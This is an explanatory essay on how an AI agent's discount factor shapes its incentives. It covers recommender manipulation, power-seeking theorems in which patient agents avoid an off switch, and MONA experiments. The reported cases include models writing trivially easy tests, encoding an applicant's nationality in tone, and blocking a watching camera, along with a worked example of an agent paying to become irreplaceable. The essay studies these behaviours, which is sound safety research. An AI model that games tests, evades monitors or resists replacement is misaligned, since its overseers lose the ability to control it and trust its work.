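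None of these three studies involved real users. According to Carroll and colleagues, companies including YouTube and Meta were working on recommenders trained for long-run engagement, and such systems had performed better in real use. But as of 2022, nobody had measured how much recommenders change people's preferences in undesirable ways.

An experiment on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election gives some indirect evidence. Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, moved some consenting users from the algorithmic feed to one that showed the newest posts first. These users spent much less time on the platforms, but after three months their political attitudes and polarization had not changed significantly. This is evidence against large, quick effects on politics, but it can't rule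 out slow ones. Both groups had already used the algorithmic feeds, in many cases for years, and three months may be too short to undo a change in taste.

The clearest measurements from a deployed system are still those of Google's ads group, where attention to the long run led to fewer ads. A longer horizon could therefore lead a company to treat its users better or to manipulate them, whichever is more profitable.

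### Patience and the pursuit of power

An agent pursuing almost any long-term goal can do more later if it stays switched on, has money and faces few restrictions. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), by Alexander Turner and colleagues, makes part of this idea precise. It measures an agent's power in a state by the best score the agent could reach from there, averaged over many possible goals.

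Suppose an agent can let people switch it off, in which case it stays off forever. Or it can keep running for one step and then settle permanently in any one of k final states. Draw the reward for each state at random, each value between 0 and 1 being equally likely. For a share of

1/2 + γ(k/(k + 1) − 1/2)

of these random goals, the agent does better by staying on. An agent with γ = 0 cares only about the next state, so it stays on for half of the goals. With three final states, the share rises to 62.5 percent at γ = 0.5 and approaches 75 percent as γ approaches 1. With 99 final states it approaches 99 percent. The patient agent avoids the off switch more often because it gives more weight to where it will end up, and staying on gives it more places to choose from.

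Turner and colleagues proved results of this kind for a large class of environments with a similar symmetry between options. When γ is close to 1, most goals favor actions that leave the agent more final states to choose from. An emptied lake offers fewer options than a full one, so a patient agent also has some reason to protect resources, though for its own later use.

These theorems describe optimal agents and count over many possible goals, but developers don't pick goals at random, and a trained system may be far from optimal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, extends the theorems to many decision-makers that are not optimal. That weakens the objection about optimality but leaves open which goals training produces. Turner also later argued, in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022), that training a system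 with a reward doesn't necessarily give it the goal of getting that reward. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, accepts that agents with random desires would lean toward choices that leave them more options later, but he thinks this gives at best weak support to the prediction that a superintelligent AI would probably cause a catastrophe.

If an agent clearly maximizes profit, we can calculate its incentive to avoid replacement without counting over possible goals. The café manager in the earlier example faces a 30 percent chance of replacement each year and counts only the profit it makes itself. If it earns 100 a year and has γ = 0.95, its future is worth about 299. Its future would be worth 2,000 if it could not be replaced, so it would pay up to about 1,700 to make itself irreplaceable. With γ = 0.5, it would pay only about 46. A manager that counted the café's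 profit under any successor would pay nothing, provided the successor did equally well.

### Training short-sighted systems on purpose

If long horizons make these investments attractive, developers could shorten the horizons. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to do this without making a system useless at long tasks. They wanted to prevent *reward hacking*, in which a system earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. They focused on multi-step hacks, where an early action sets up a later payoff, because a human may not notice anything wrong with any single step.

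Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) trains each action only on its own immediate reward, as if γ were 0, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning also credits an action with the rewards that follow it. To keep the system useful, an overseer adds a second reward for how much the action seems likely to help later. The planning then comes from the overseer's judgment of what will work, and the system gains nothing from a scheme that the overseer wouldn't recognize as useful.

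The researchers tested the method in three settings:

- **Programming.** A language model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests so simple that almost any program passed. MONA earned a lower training reward but wrote programs that did better on separate, high-quality tests.
- **Loan applications.** A model rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality and then decided from the rewritten text. In the invented data, nationality predicted the right answer every time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, nationality made no difference to its decisions.
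- **A grid game.** An agent should push one box into a hole while a camera watches. With a long horizon, it learned to block the camera and push in two boxes. With MONA it pushed in one.

MONA doesn't prevent hacks that take only one step, and it leaves the system with a reason to mislead the overseer about the current action. It also lowers performance, because the system can't learn good strategies that the overseer fails to appreciate. The researchers give the example of a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts thought was a blunder until it helped win the game. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025 and intended it for much more capable ones.

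The quality of the overseer also matters. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced the exact approval in the grid game with approval from a model trained to judge actions. In the original results, agents given ordinary training blocked the camera in 91.5 percent of runs, while agents trained with MONA and exact approval behaved as intended in 99.9 percent. Heath's best agent with learned approval never blocked the camera, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9 percent of runs. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so much of the shortfall may come from too little training.

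### What a short horizon also removes

Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control any state after the current one. It won't block a camera now to score later, but for the same reason it won't keep the café's regulars happy in order to earn more from them next year. On its own, a short-sighted manager buys the stale lot to save 50, however large L is.

The overseer has to give the manager the missing reason to refuse stale food. If the café's owner expects the food to cost 180 in lost business, the owner can subtract 180 from the reward for buying it, and the manager refuses. The owner can also subtract something for the neighbours' lost sleep, which a patient profit maximizer would ignore. But if the owner never thinks about the quality of the food, the manager buys all of it. A patient manager that had worked out how the regulars would react would have refused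 without the owner's help.

The owner also can't base the approval on whether the regulars later leave. In the loan test, the researchers tried basing approval of each rewritten application on the decision a fixed copy of the model then made from it. The hints about nationality came back, because the system could now earn approval by influencing the copy. The owner could still learn from other sources, such as the history of other cafés or experiments like those of Google's ads group.

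Krueger and colleagues found the same trade-off. To undo the effect of the outer loop, they moved each agent to a different copy of its environment at every step, so that another agent received the benefit of its actions. This greatly reduced cooperation in the simple test but didn't work well in the news simulation. An agent that never returns has no reason to manipulate its users, but it also has no reason to treat them well. The researchers point out that having no incentive to change people's preferences is different from having an incentive to preserve them.

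An intermediate horizon sometimes works best. When Farquhar and colleagues made the overseer's judgments noisier in the grid game, agents with very short horizons failed at the task, those with long ones blocked the camera, and some in between did what the designers wanted. The café's cook is also safe only between two discount factors. But the range that works differs between attributes. If the cooking machine costs 100, a manager with γ between 0.714 and 0.9 refuses the stale lot and looks after the cook. If it costs 30, the manager keeps the cook only if γ is below about 0.667, so no discount factor protects both the cook and the regulars.
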